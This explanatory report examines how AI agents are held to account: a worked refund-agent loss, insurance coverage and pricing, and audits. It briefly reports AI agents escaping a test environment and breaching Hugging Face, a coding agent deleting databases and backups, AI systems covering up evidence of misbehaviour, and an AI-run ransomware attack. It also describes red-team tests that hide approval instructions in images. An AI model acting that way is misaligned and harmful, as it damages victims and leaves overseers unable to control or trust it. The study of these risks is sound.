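# When autonomous AI is held to account: audit and insurance after the fact, or control in real time

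## The stages between an AI agent's action and a remedy

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with outside effects, such as payments or database changes, with little or no human involvement. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent works through a task by calling one piece of software after another. Companies want agents mostly because nobody has to approve each step, but this also makes misunderstandings more harmful. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent with less human oversight has more room to misread what its user meant and to act on the misreading.

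When an AI agent's action causes harm, courts, insurers and auditors usually respond. They take weeks, months or years to handle a case, while an agent can repeat one mistake hundreds of times in a weekend. Insurers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether these institutions can cope with that speed, or whether agents have to be controlled closer to the moment they act.

### Who answers for an agent

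Statistics on AI agents depend on how an agent is defined. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance with co-authors from insurers, AI companies and universities, counts a system as an agent only if it acts "with limited or no human oversight". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. In its sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests from a model to outside software), 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, so much of that activity is borderline under the narrower definition or outside it. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and could see only part of each customer's system.

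Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe accountability as a procedure in which an actor faces a forum that can question it, judge it, and require correction or some other consequence. For an AI agent's action, this involves four tasks: explaining what happened, stopping the action, paying for the damage, and correcting the practice behind it. A log of the agent's activity helps with the explanation but does none of the other three, so a firm can have a complete log of a loss that nobody ever pays for.

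An agent has no money of its own, so these jobs fall to the people and firms around it. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, supplies the underlying AI model. The developer builds an agent on that model, the deployer uses the agent in its own business or service, and the user gives it instructions. One firm can hold several of these roles, and fault can spread across all of them. Shi and DiFranzo describe a model provider that documents its safeguards, a deployer that grants the agent far too much access, and a tool supplier that carries out a change without keeping the identifier an auditor would need to find it.

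### A refund agent, from permission to changed practice

Suppose a retailer has an agent that issues 200 refunds an hour around the clock. The retailer and its figures are invented, but Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has added refund-processing agents to its customer-service range, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

The first stage is permission. The retailer connects the agent to its payment system, gives it the written returns policy and lets it refund up to $200 without asking anyone. With this access, the agent can already do things the policy does not allow.

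At 6 p.m. on a Friday, somebody uploads a new version of the policy, and the agent misreads a clause about damaged goods. From then on, one refund in twenty goes to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The agent issues ten of these wrong refunds an hour, at an average of $50 each, for a total of $500 an hour.

The retailer also sells goods for small outside firms and deducts refunds from what it owes them. Part of the loss therefore falls on sellers who never dealt with the agent, may not know it exists, and won't notice the deduction until their next payout.

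Detection happens at 10 a.m. on Monday, when a clerk in the finance department notices that refunds are up. The agent has issued 12,800 refunds in 64 hours, and 640 of them are wrong. Stopping it takes another three hours, because the clerk has no authority to cut the agent off from the payment system and has to find an engineer who does. By 1 p.m. the agent has issued 670 wrong refunds, totaling $33,500.

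The next stage is attribution, which means establishing who was at fault. The model provider blames an ambiguous policy, the retailer blames the model, and the developer's software may have passed the model only half the document. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same prompts on the model without the developer's software to see whether the error recurs. This works only if somebody kept the inputs and the tool calls. Trout and colleagues also expect few claims to be large enough to justify the effort, and a loss of $33,500 probably isn't large enough.

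The sellers receive compensation in the fourth month. In the sixth, the retailer changes its practice by testing every new policy text on old cases before the agent may use it. Real firms also take this last step. According to the Wharton business school, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an outage in which an AI agent had played a part.

### Four delays

The delay to detection runs from the first harmful action until someone who can respond knows about it (64 hours for the retailer). The delay to stopping runs from detection until the agent can no longer repeat the action (three hours). The delay to compensation runs from the harm until the person who suffered it receives the money (four months). The delay to learning runs from the first harmful action until a changed practice is in force wherever the same fault could recur (six months).

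Only the first two determine how large this particular loss becomes. With *r* refunds an hour, a share *p* of them wrong, an average value *v*, and delays *D* to detection and *S* to stopping, the loss is

*L* = *r* × *p* × *v* × (*D* + *S*) = 200 × 0.05 × $50 × 67 = $33,500.

The formula leaves out the delay to compensation, though that delay may matter most to the sellers. The delay to learning determines how often the same mistake can happen again. If the retailer revises its policy monthly, a six-month delay gives the mistake about six more chances to occur, and it can also occur at other retailers using the same agent unless somebody warns them. Insurers face this problem too. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards, by which time many of the lessons will be out of date.

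A mechanism can shorten one delay without shortening the others. If an alarm alerts the retailer at 7 p.m. on Friday, detection takes one hour instead of 64. But if the only person who can act on it comes in on Monday and cuts off the agent's access at 1 p.m., the loss is still $33,500. If the alarm cuts off access automatically, the loss falls to $500, but any seller affected in that first hour waits just as long for the money, and the way policy changes reach the agent still needs fixing. An insurer that pays the retailer within a week helps the retailer, but the retailer decides whether to pay the sellers any sooner.

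Legal deadlines can also apply to only one step. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to hand a customer stuck with a chatbot over to a person within 15 minutes, or to call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Where each mechanism acts

After-the-fact accountability covers the lawsuits, insurance claims, audits and penalties that follow an agent's action. In an audit, someone outside the team that runs an AI system examines the system or its operator against stated criteria. Real-time control covers any means of blocking, pausing or changing an action before or while it takes effect. Its strictest form is the pre-execution check, which a proposed action must pass before the agent can carry it out. Continuous monitoring, the ongoing collection and review of data on an agent's behaviour, can be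 part of accountability or control, depending on whether it includes the power to stop an action. Much of it relies on telemetry, the data a running system sends about its own activity.

| Mechanism | Where it falls on the timeline | Delay it acts on | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | Before the agent gets permission | None directly; it may prevent the fault | Testers pass the agent on the old policy text |
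| Pre-execution check | Between the proposed refund and the payment | Detection and stopping, for errors the check can recognise | A rule compares each refund with the order record and blocks those outside the policy |
| Continuous monitoring | While the agent runs | Detection; stopping only if it comes with that power | An alert reports the rise on Friday evening |
| Periodic audit | At set intervals | Detection of faults that everyone else missed; learning | The next round of tests exposes the misread clause |
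| Insurance claim | After the loss | Compensation; learning, if the insurer passes on what it finds | The retailer recovers part of its loss |
| Lawsuit | After the loss, when the parties cannot agree | Compensation; learning, through the judgment or the fear of one | A seller sues for the money the retailer deducted |

Small differences in where a check sits in the sequence matter a lot. Shi and DiFranzo observe that if an approval step comes after payment, it records consent too late. A check that reads only the agent's own summary of the case will probably pass the agent's mistake, whereas one that looks up the order date has a chance of catching it. If quarterly tests were the retailer's only safeguard, a fault that began the day after a test could run for about 90 days, long enough for 21,600 wrong refunds worth a little over a million dollars.

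Whether a person or software checks an agent's actions depends on speed. A person approving every refund around the clock would have 18 seconds for each, so software has to do most of the checking at this volume. Even where human approval is feasible, people use it less over time. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, which works as long as they can step in before the harm is done.

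Outsiders can seldom tell which of these mechanisms an agent has. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described records of the agent's activity, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action. One person did the main coding, and the sample favoured detailed documents. Firms may also have controls they do not publish.

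### What can be undone, and what money can repair

Delay would matter less if every action could be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can recover from them. At the retailer, looking up an order has no effect. Overwriting an internal note is restorable if a copy was saved, someone has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action is compensable when a known further step achieves an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost. It is hard to recover when recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. E-mailing the wrong person what a customer bought is irreversible, because nobody can take back the disclosure.

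A wrong refund is harder to classify. It looks compensable if the retailer can charge the customer's card again for a known fee, but hard to recover if the retailer has to chase the customer. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements as irreversible outright. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when compensation is possible but costs too much, as with a $50 refund that takes $80 of staff time to recover. Reversibility therefore depends partly on circumstances, and the presence of an "undo" command does little to establish that an action is reversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased a colleague's later work every time there was any. Reversing the entire weekend's refunds would similarly undo legitimate ones, since 12,730 of the 13,400 went to customers who were entitled to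 them.

Anthropic's classifier labelled 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue labels 115 of 536 available tools, or 21.5%, as irreversible. The figures are compatible because Anthropic measured how often agents used such tools, in a sample that was nearly half software engineering, while the catalogue counts the tools available. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent whose whole job is to send money out.

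Means of recovery are scarce. In the systems that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, the rarest form of rollback is undoing an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 2 of their 63 documents clearly described a recovery route. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a system's state before any destructive action, but notes that this works only within the system's own domain. For sent e-mails and calls to other companies' services, it relies more on checks made beforehand.

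Whether somebody can undo an action is separate from whether money can repair the loss. The retailer may never recover a wrong refund, but a seller who gets the $50 back with interest has lost little. Conversely, if the agent cancels an order for medical supplies, staff can reinstate it the next morning, but money may not make up for the customer's night without the supplies. Delay can also make a loss harder to repair with money. Waiting four months is a nuisance to a large seller but may put a small one out of business, and the original sum would then repair very little.

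### Three positions

Supporters of after-the-fact accountability argue that the firms behind an agent should explain, pay for and correct the harm it causes, and that expecting to do so gives them a reason to prevent it. Others, including Trout and colleagues, want insurers to test and monitor agents throughout the policy, at first through frequent audits and later through telemetry from model providers and cloud companies. Supporters of pre-execution checks, such as Mavračić in *Governing AI that actually listens*, want rules that travel with the agent and allow, block or escalate each action at the moment of decision.

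## How insurers cover and price losses from AI agents

A retailer can buy insurance to cover part of a loss like the $33,500 in wrong refunds. Whether the insurer has to pay depends on the policy's wording, much of which dates from before companies used AI agents.

### From application to claim

The retailer applies for insurance, usually through a broker. Insurers ask any business about its revenue, sector and customers. Trout and colleagues would also ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and who in the company manages the risk. They would check whether that person knows the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: processing input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers'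 messages, looks up their orders and sends out money.

An underwriter uses the questionnaire answers to decide whether to cover the risk and on what terms. The premium is the price of the cover. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, sometimes with a lower sublimit for one kind of loss, and the deductible is the part of each loss that the retailer pays itself. An exclusion names a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. According to Trout and colleagues, applicants often fill in questionnaires incorrectly, some through misunderstanding and others deliberately.

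After a loss, the retailer notifies the insurer, and a claims adjuster works out whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. Money that the retailer itself lost through wrong refunds is a first-party loss. If sellers sue the retailer over refunds it deducted from their payouts, that is a liability claim. A policy can cover one without the other, so coverage can depend on whose loss it is.

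### Silent coverage in older policies

Companies tend to hold several insurance policies, each covering a different kind of loss. Coverage is called silent when a policy covers AI losses but neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes the main types of policy and how insurers are changing them. The agent losses in this table are illustrations.

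| Policy | What it normally covers | A loss an agent might cause | Direction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, data breaches and their costs | An outsider tricks an agent into exposing customer records | Mostly keeping AI-related security failures covered |
| Technology and professional liability | Claims over faulty products or negligent services | A software firm's agent corrupts a client's accounts | Some insurers exclude AI errors, others name and cover them |
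| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | An agent publishes a false accusation | Optional exclusions for generative AI |
| Directors' liability | Claims against a company's leadership | Shareholders sue over misleading statements about agent controls | Some very broad exclusions |
| Employment practices | Claims such as discrimination | An agent unlawfully screens out job applicants | Some very broad exclusions |

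Policyholders can benefit when a policy doesn't mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that many older policies offer broad cover with no AI exclusion. However, the insurer never charged for the risk, and neither side knows how a court will interpret the wording.

Cyber insurance may not cover a loss caused by an AI agent. Most cyber policies respond to a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee stealing data, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026. An agent can cause a loss without such an event. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted production databases and their backups in nine seconds. There was no attacker, and the agent used valid credentials with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When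 AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues that such a case may not trigger payment under a policy whose wording assumes an intruder.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, insurance may cover the victim but not the agent's operator. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, typical cyber policies cover a victim of unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or software. The operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover its liability for the attack. Its professional liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the operator, so the victim would have to identify something the operator did or failed to do.

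How a claimant frames a case can also determine which policy applies. Fenwick calls this classification risk. For example, if a hiring tool is biased, a discrimination claim could go to the employment insurer, while a claim that the tool malfunctioned could go to the technology insurer.

The refund retailer could hold every policy in the table and recover nothing. Nobody broke into its systems, was injured or lost physical property. Sellers might argue that the retailer served them negligently, which could lead to a claim on its professional liability policy. But the retailer's own overpayments aren't clearly covered by any of the policies, unless its cyber policy also covers system failures and defines them broadly.

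### What the exclusions remove

Much of the US insurance market uses standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements, or additions that change a policy, for general liability insurance. The trade publication Carrier Management printed Verisk's own description of them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
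- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work.

ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it applies both to agents built on language models and to chatbots that only answer questions. Trout and colleagues object that this groups together systems with very different risks. These forms would change little for the refund retailer, though, because a wrong refund is a purely financial loss.

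The "absolute" exclusions go much further. In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced one for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary liability insurance, the last of which covers people who manage other people's money or benefits. According to Carrier Management, the exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, to a company's AI policies and procedures, and even to a failure to identify AI content from someone else. The law firm Lathrop GPM lists other targets of absolute exclusions, including statements by chatbots, products that incorporate AI, and regulatory investigations into how a company manages AI risk. If shareholders sued the retailer's directors for supervising the refund agent badly, an exclusion like this could leave the directors without cover.

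Small differences in wording affect how broadly an exclusion applies. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. "Arising out of" is broader and may remove cover even when AI played only an incidental part in the loss.

It is much less clear how many policies contain these exclusions. US regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. An insurer can file in many states, so the total can't be used to count insurers. An insurer can also get a form approved and never attach it to a policy.

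Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's endorsements, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. Stewarts wrote in December 2026 that cyber insurers had not widely adopted exclusions that would deny cover to a victim like Hugging Face. Artzt and deVadoss claim in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have already adopted ISO's wording or something broader. That is hard to accept when someone who helped write the endorsements doesn't know how many insurers use them, though renewals may eventually prove the claim right.

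Insurers also have a commercial reason to limit AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive now that AI is part of so many business operations. She also said that no leading court case yet shows how judges will interpret the exclusions.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage is insurance that explicitly includes AI losses and is priced for them. Munich Re, which insures businesses and other insurers, sells it to companies that design or use AI models, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Its limits go up to $50 million, a spokesman said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Other sellers include AXA XL and the specialist insurer Armilla. Two startups with ties to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting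 Company (AIUC) and Testudo, also work in this field.

Reuters lists model underperformance, false or misleading output and infringement of intellectual property among the risks that Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover. Cowbell has designed a policy more specifically for agents, available to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers losses that occur when AI systems exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data, or produce inaccurate or unsafe output. Payments may include misdirected transactions, the cost of correcting output and runaway bills for AI usage. Cowbell's policy comes closest to what the refund retailer needs, though the parties could still argue about whether a $50 refund to the wrong customer is a "misdirected" transaction.

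Sellers also refuse to cover many risks. Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, and avoids anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a retailer that switched models mid-year might lose its cover without noticing. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. This could exclude most of what a buyer wants covered, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control any given output.

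Limits on AI cover are low for the largest buyers and can be lower than other businesses expect. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Hindustan Times that major AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. Infosecurity Magazine warns that ordinary cyber insurance may have sublimits, so a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

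Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing policies instead of excluding AI. Executives and analysts told Reuters in August 2026 that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing and adapting their wording for agents. Some described talks about two targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once. The other would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

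In November 2026, the broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change how they underwrite and price, because human safeguards are becoming less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Anthropic found that experienced users more often let an agent run without manual approval, which gives that warning some support. A premium that assumes a person approves each payment will be too low if the person has stopped doing so.

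### How new is the risk?

Trout and colleagues make the most detailed case that insurers are unprepared, and some of these authors stand to gain if insurers agree. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a certification standard for agents. The author list shows four AIUC employees, although the report's disclaimer gives the number as three. Other co-authors work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon, or for AI companies. Trout's co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

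Trout and colleagues call the gap between two survey results a red flag. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters who answered one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. But "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and the underwriters' clients may be better than average because underwriters turn bad risks away. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect but doubt that it explains the whole gap.

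Others in the industry consider the risk less novel, which would make the strongest warnings overblown. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, told Reuters that AI is "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". She said QBE's cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. She didn't address the report, which four of her QBE colleagues co-wrote.

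Her argument works well for break-ins, where the insurer already knows what sort of damage to expect. Trout and colleagues reply that agents also differ from earlier risks because, although attackers can trick employees too, only agents can all be changed by an update on the same day. The refund case is even less like Davis's example because it involves no conventional cyber incident.

### Working out a premium

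Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula:

*Premium* = (*severity* × *probability* × *exposure* × *system* × *sector* × *correlation*) ÷ (1 − *margin*)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the agent acts, and exposure is how often it acts. The next three terms are multipliers for the agent's design and safeguards, the sector it works in, and the risk that many policyholders suffer losses together. The margin is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit.

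All the figures that follow are invented. The retailer's agent issues 200 refunds an hour, or about 1.75 million a year. Suppose one refund in 50,000 sets off a serious error, meaning a run of wrong refunds like the one that began on Friday evening, and each run costs $20,000. The retailer can then expect 35 serious errors a year, for an average annual loss of

1,750,000 × (1 ÷ 50,000) × $20,000 = $700,000.

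The insurer applies a multiplier of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.0 for an average sector and 1.2 for correlated loss:

$700,000 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 1.2 = $672,000.

With a margin of 20%, the premium is $672,000 ÷ 0.8 = $840,000.

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so the 20% would also have to cover salaries and commissions. The multipliers are largely a matter of judgement, but Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, so a multiplier of 0.8 for safeguards is plausible.

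Delay raises the premium by increasing severity, the cost of each error. A fault that loses $500 an hour costs $20,000 if it runs for 40 hours. If the retailer could reliably stop every fault after 10 hours, each would cost $5,000, and the premium would fall to $210,000. The insurer would want evidence before offering that price, since a retailer that promises to respond in 10 hours may still take 40.

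With these figures, the retailer might also reasonably decide not to buy insurance. If it suffers about 35 similar errors every year, it can budget for them and avoid paying the insurer's margin. Insurance would be more useful against one loss of $7 million every ten years. This also averages $700,000 a year, so with the same multipliers the formula again gives a premium of $840,000. But the insurer would need to hold much more capital to be sure of paying the claim. Trout and colleagues make this point about rare, severe losses in general, and by their reasoning the insurer would have to charge more than the formula gives.

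### Why past losses are a poor guide

The retailer's error rate is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Car insurers can use years of accident records because next year's drivers will resemble last year's, but agents change too quickly for that approach. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the agents available when a one-year policy renews could handle tasks about eight times as long as those available when it began. The retailer may also have changed its agent's model, tools or permissions by then.

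Underwriters can partly replace loss history with tests, but measuring rare errors takes many tests. Suppose the agent processes 50,000 realistic test refunds without a serious error. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 16,700. An insurer pricing at that rate would charge a premium of $2.52 million instead of $840,000. To rule out an error rate above one in 50,000, the insurer would need about 150,000 tests without a serious error, and it would have to start again with a new model.

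The public record of AI incidents is also ambiguous. AIUC's indices of AI incidents and usage show that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. But the possible cost of a single incident seems to have risen. Trout and colleagues contrast a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. They warn that the indices combine very different events and that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Public incident databases also rarely record what an incident cost.

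Severity is easier to estimate, because many mistakes by agents resemble mistakes by people. If an employee gives a customer bad financial advice, the insurer has some idea of what the customer can claim. Insurers have also worked with very little loss history before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers priced accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s, probably helped by engineers who inspected the plants. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents, so an inspection of an agent becomes outdated much sooner.

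### Correlated loss

Insurance depends on only a few policyholders having losses in the same year. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 130, so $130 million would nearly always be enough. Now suppose the losses all come from one fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and hits every firm at once. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

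According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims that all stem from one AI provider's error.

Agents share several causes of failure. Three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the business market, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing delusions. Researchers also found a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, that exposed all its agents to theft of customer data. Similarly, one court ruling can make thousands of companies liable for something they had all considered acceptable.

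Attackers can create correlated losses too. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig reported what it believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in by exploiting a flaw that already had a fix and using credentials that nobody had ever changed. Many other companies have the same weaknesses. Artzt and deVadoss point out that an agent could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of them at once.

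Trout and colleagues consider correlated AI losses low or manageable so far, although their opening summary describes a "potential time bomb". Weaknesses common to nearly all agents have not yet caused a major loss, and developers fix many faults quickly. Model providers offer several kinds of model, and most developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps most in an outage, because developers notice when a model stops responding. If the model keeps responding but makes wrong decisions that nobody notices, developers have no reason to switch.

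The multiplier of 1.2 adds $140,000 to the retailer's premium, which would cover little of the insurer's losses if thousands of other retailers claimed in the same week. Insurers therefore protect themselves mainly with low coverage limits and with exclusions for large failures at a model provider. Trout and colleagues suggest that industry-wide funds and governments cover the worst catastrophes.

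### How a claims adjuster establishes cause

Cyber insurers often help contain the damage before settling a claim, by running a 24-hour hotline and sending in lawyers and forensic specialists from an approved list. Trout and colleagues want the same service for AI agents, with engineers who can isolate a faulty system or return it to a safe state. They say this technical capability is still at an early stage.

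The adjuster then reconstructs what happened from the agent's inputs, tool calls and decisions, and compares what the retailer did with what it had promised in its application. For the refund case, the adjuster would want the policy text from Friday evening, the portion that reached the model, and the results of any tests run before the upload. Some evidence may no longer exist. If an agent acted on hidden instructions in someone else's web page, the owner may have changed the page before anyone looks.

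The cause of an error is especially important when the policy excludes faults in the underlying model. If the model still misreads the clause when the adjuster reruns the case without the developer's software, the exclusion may apply. One rerun is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The adjuster would also have to check the developer's instructions to the model, any extra data used to train it, and the system that retrieved the document. Without records of all this, the parties would only postpone their argument about the policy's wording until there is a claim.

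The adjuster also has to decide how many losses there were. Suppose the policy covers the full $33,500, with a deductible of $1,000 for each loss. If each of the 670 wrong refunds counts as a separate loss, none comes close to $1,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If the misread clause counts as a single loss, the insurer pays $32,500. Policies often group related errors together, but courts have struggled to decide which errors are related. When a policy limits the payment for each event, the two sides' positions may reverse, because a policyholder with a very large loss will want to count as many events as possible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy say how to count losses, for instance by specifying whether similar errors from one bad dataset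 count as one loss.

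## How auditors examine AI systems

Unlike a claims adjuster, who starts work after a loss, an auditor can also examine an agent before anything goes wrong. "Audit" can refer to at least three jobs: reviewing an organisation's procedures, testing a system, and reconstructing an incident. A company can do well in one and badly in the others.

### Procedures, systems and incidents

A procedure review examines how an organisation manages its AI. The auditor reads policies and records of decisions, interviews staff, and checks a sample of cases to see whether people follow the rules. This requires access to documents and people, but not to the agent. At the retailer, the auditor would ask who may upload a new returns policy and who can cut off the agent's access to payments at weekends. The answers could have revealed the three-hour delay in stopping the agent before that delay caused any losses.

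A reviewer can also find that a company's evidence is too weak for its claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic used as evidence.

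Technical testing examines what a system does. Testers usually give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). To test an agent, they also need its tools, ideally connected to a copy of the payment system so that no real money moves.

How much auditors can learn depends on their time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, sending requests to several versions of it and seeing limited non-public information. The next level takes months at least. Auditors get a partial view of the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of earlier incidents, and interviews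 with staff. They can also remove safeguards one by one, which helps them learn whether the model itself behaves well or a filter catches its bad output.

Even good tests may not predict how an AI system will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

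Reconstructing an incident requires the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would then try to trace the behaviour to its cause, such as a training run that rewarded it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

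The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had far less time than that. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators made these admissions themselves.

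The records may also be unreliable. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect their observability tools, which record what a system does, as critical security infrastructure.

### One audit, step by step

AIUC-1 is a published standard for AI agents, maintained by the insurance startup AIUC. Suppose the retailer wants an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent, perhaps because its insurer will consider the result when setting the premium. The details of the retailer's audit are invented, but the requirements come from the standard and the firms that work with it.

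Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, starts by defining the agent under assessment, reviewing its architecture and agreeing what evidence the auditor will need. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate has a lot of say over what the audit covers. If the retailer includes the agent but leaves out the system that feeds it the returns policy, the auditor may never look at where Friday's fault began.

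AIUC-1's criteria include controls for privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, mentions keeping logs that can support an investigation and telling users when they are dealing with an AI system. Both matter for a refund agent, while other controls, such as guardrails against large cyber-attacks, matter less.

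The auditor then compares the retailer's documents with the agent it runs. Sensiba says AIUC-1 requires a review of production code, configuration and logs. The retailer's written policy might require a manager to approve refunds above $200, while the configuration lets the agent issue them without approval. An auditor who read only the policy would miss this.

Testers then measure the agent's performance on ordinary cases. They could replay 1,000 old refund requests with known correct answers and count the agent's mistakes. In red teaming, they try to make the agent fail. One message might claim to come from the finance department, and another might hide an instruction to approve the refund inside a photo of a broken lamp. According to Sensiba, an agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can get a certificate.

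Suppose 40 of 2,000 hostile messages produce a wrong refund. The auditor records these failures as findings, with evidence and a judgement of how serious each one is, and the retailer gets time to fix them. The retailer might add a check that compares every refund with the order record. In the re-test, the testers repeat the 40 messages and write new variants, because the retailer could have blocked the exact wording without fixing the weakness. They also repeat the ordinary cases, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass the red teaming. If the results meet the criteria, the retailer receives its certificate.

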